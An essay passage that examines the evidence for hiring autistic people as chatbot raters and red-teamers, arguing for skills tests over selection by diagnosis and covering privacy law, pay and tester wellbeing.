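Another popular figure, 30%, has a similar history. Robert Austin and Gary Pisano's *Neurodiversity as a Competitive Advantage* (2017), which SHRM republished from *Harvard Business Review*, describes a Hewlett Packard Enterprise programme that placed more than 30 people in software-testing jobs at an Australian government department. "Preliminary results" suggested that the neurodiverse teams were 30% more productive than the others. A Deloitte article says that "research suggests" a 30% gain for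 teams with neurodivergent members in some roles, a figure that probably comes from the same programme. In 2025, Olusunle's *How neurodivergent minds could humanize AI governance* cited Deloitte for a 30% gain in "innovation-focused roles".

Software testing is much like red-teaming, so the Australian result would be interesting if anyone had reported how many bugs the teams found. Higher productivity could just as well mean that they completed more tests. The programmes were also highly selective. According to Austin and Pisano, candidates who did well at an informal first meeting went through two to six weeks of assessment and training, and applicants to the programme at SAP, a software company, included people with master's degrees in engineering and statistics. An employer that chose neurotypical testers this carefully might also see a 30% gain.

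The same article has an anecdote about the testers that better fits the argument for varied teams. One client's projects always went into crisis just before launch, and the testers kept questioning why everyone accepted this, until the client redesigned its process. Presumably the client's staff had noticed the crises too, so the testers' contribution was refusing to treat them as normal.

Independent studies report more modest results. Bury, Hedley and colleagues (2020), in *The autism advantage at work*, searched nine databases for research on how autistic people perform at work or on work-like tasks. They found six studies, only two of them quantitative. In one, 13 autistic adults and a matched group searched images of luggage for prohibited items. The autistic adults found no more items and were slower, but in the second set of 160 images they became better at clearing safe bags, while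 the others did not. Raising fewer false alarms while finding the same number of items is a gain in accuracy. But with only 13 autistic participants, the result is a better reason to run a larger study than to set a hiring policy.

In the other quantitative study, *Employers’ perception of the costs and the benefits of hiring individuals*, Australian employers rated 59 autistic employees and 96 non-autistic ones. The autistic employees got better ratings for attention to detail, but more of them were rated below standard for flexibility. Employers who know that someone is autistic may see attention to detail because they expect it. Bury and colleagues concluded that no strong evidence exists for or against an autism advantage at work. SAP, which runs one of the best-known autism hiring programmes, itself calls research on the benefits "nascent".

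The closest thing to a direct test of autistic annotators is a three-month pilot for US airport security in 2021. Sandia National Laboratories' *Neurodiverse Support for National Security AI Initiatives* (2022), a set of slides that includes the annotation contractor's results, compares 15 autistic annotators with four experts from the Transportation Security Administration. After two months of training, the annotators labelled 3D X-ray images with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for the experts. The annotators took longer, at 1.68 minutes per image compared with 1.20.

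Matching experts after two months is impressive, and it is good evidence that the annotators could do the job. It isn't evidence of an autistic advantage, because there was no comparison group of non-autistic beginners with the same training. The slides also give only one accuracy figure, which could hide differences in missed threats and false alarms. Finding an object in an X-ray is very different from noticing that a pleasant paragraph has left out the rent.

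### Testing for the skill itself

A company that wants raters who notice flattery can give applicants answers with planted flattery and hire the people who find it. This would work much better than choosing by diagnosis, even if autistic raters were better at this on average.

Suppose that their average ability to tell faulty answers from sound ones were 0.3 standard deviations higher. A randomly chosen autistic rater would then beat a randomly chosen neurotypical rater about 58% of the time, and hiring by diagnosis would gain the company 0.3 standard deviations. Under the assumptions used to plan the experiment above, scores on an 80-answer test would correlate at about 0.87 with true ability. Hiring the top tenth of applicants by score would gain:

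0.87 × 1.75 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations

Here 1.75 is how many standard deviations above the mean the top tenth of a normal distribution lies, on average. Even a 20-answer test would gain roughly 1.1 standard deviations. Testing would also find the neurotypical applicants who are good at the job and spare autistic applicants from being hired for a talent they lack.

Airport security offers a precedent for hiring and monitoring. *XRIndex* is a short test of how well people detect threats in X-ray images. Its developers had earlier suggested that people with high attention to detail, as measured by part of the AQ, may suit X-ray screening. But *XRIndex* notes that attention to detail does not necessarily go with other autistic traits in the general population, so an employer who wants it has little reason to look for an autism diagnosis.

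Many airports also project stored images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes. Real threats are so rare that screeners become less inclined to report them and get almost no feedback. The projected images help with both problems and let the airport measure how well screeners detect threats. A company could similarly mix known faults into its raters' ordinary work and tell them afterwards what they missed. It would also need to include answers known to be sound, so that it could count false alarms.

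A skills test can still be unfair. Tight time limits would penalise slow readers, and if the instructions don't make clear what counts as a fault, the test would partly measure how well applicants guess. Scoring applicants by their agreement with existing raters would select people who miss the same faults as those raters.

### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

No company or laboratory appears to have published results from a programme that recruited neurodivergent people to rate chatbot answers or red-team a chatbot. The company auticon offers such ratings as a service but gives no accuracy figures for them.

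Enabled Intelligence, a US company, recruits neurodivergent people to label military and government data, which is close to recruiting them as raters. According to Axios' *Neurodivergent workers' AI edge* (2024), more than half its workforce was neurodivergent, and it was running a boot camp for another 100 people. *Redefining Talent Strategy in the AI Economy* (2026), by Melwood, a non-profit partner that helps train the annotators, reports "record-breaking accuracy" on national security projects but gives neither the accuracy nor the previous record.

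Other schemes recruit for technology jobs in general. Salivio (2026), in *DXC marks five years of Dandelion neurodivergent scheme*, reports that the IT company DXC has supported more than 30 people in the UK. Two years after finishing, 95.8% were still employed at DXC or elsewhere, by the scheme's definition of retention (a figure consistent with 23 of 24 people). This suggests that the support works, but retention doesn't measure how many faults people find.

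### Diagnoses, law and disclosure

Selecting raters by neurotype also means collecting diagnoses, which the law restricts. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, health information is a special category of data that a company may process only on particular grounds, such as explicit consent. An autism diagnosis is health information, and a score on an autistic-traits questionnaire may be too. An employer can't safely rely on consent alone, because workers and applicants may not feel free to refuse.

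In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities before making a job offer. Giving every applicant the AQ could break that rule. Employers may test whether people can do the job, but a test that tends to screen out disabled people has to be job-related and consistent with business necessity. A test in which applicants evaluate chatbot answers is far easier to justify than a personality questionnaire. The Act's employment rules generally don't cover independent contractors, and many raters are contractors, so a company could treat them badly without breaking the law.

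Employers can invite people to disclose voluntarily in some circumstances, such as part of a genuine affirmative action programme in the United States, but many will decline. According to a RAND research brief on neurodiversity in national security, many neurodivergent people don't disclose because they fear discrimination. A company that compares raters who disclosed with everyone else will therefore have some autistic people in both groups.

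Publishing results by neurotype can also expose individual raters when groups are small. If a pool of 100 contains one autistic rater, a chart of "autistic raters' scores" shows that person's scores to anyone who knows who the autistic rater is. The company should store neurotype data separately from names and performance records, and publish results by group only when the groups are large enough to hide individuals.

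### Pay, expectations and distress

Praise for autistic talent can become a burden. Bury, Hedley and colleagues (2019) warn in *If you've employed one person with autism …*, a letter responding to Austin and Pisano, that the stereotype of the gifted nerd plays down people's need for support and may put them under pressure to outperform their colleagues. Daniel Wendler, an autistic psychologist quoted in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says neurodivergent workers will thrive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), similarly warns against putting neurodivergent people on a pedestal. An autistic rater who is hired to catch what others miss may unfairly be seen as a disappointment if they catch only about as much as other raters do.

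Paying per item could make matters worse. At the speeds in the airport pilot, the autistic annotators would have earned 29% less per hour than the experts for equally accurate work. Inexperience probably explains some of that gap, but autistic participants were also slower in the luggage study. Hourly pay avoids the problem and gives everyone less reason to skip the comment box. It should also cover training, since Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unpaid training among US data workers' complaints.

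Red-teaming can also be distressing. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that testers' mental health is a workplace safety issue, because testers have to play malicious people and draw harmful content out of a model. They look for safeguards in how actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators cope with similar demands.

This strain is more personal for an autistic tester who spends the day getting a chatbot to insult autistic people. Testers should be able to refuse a topic or stop partway through without losing pay, and they shouldn't have to explain their own history to justify a report. A company also shouldn't assume that its autistic testers want this work, since some would rather check the chatbot's physics.
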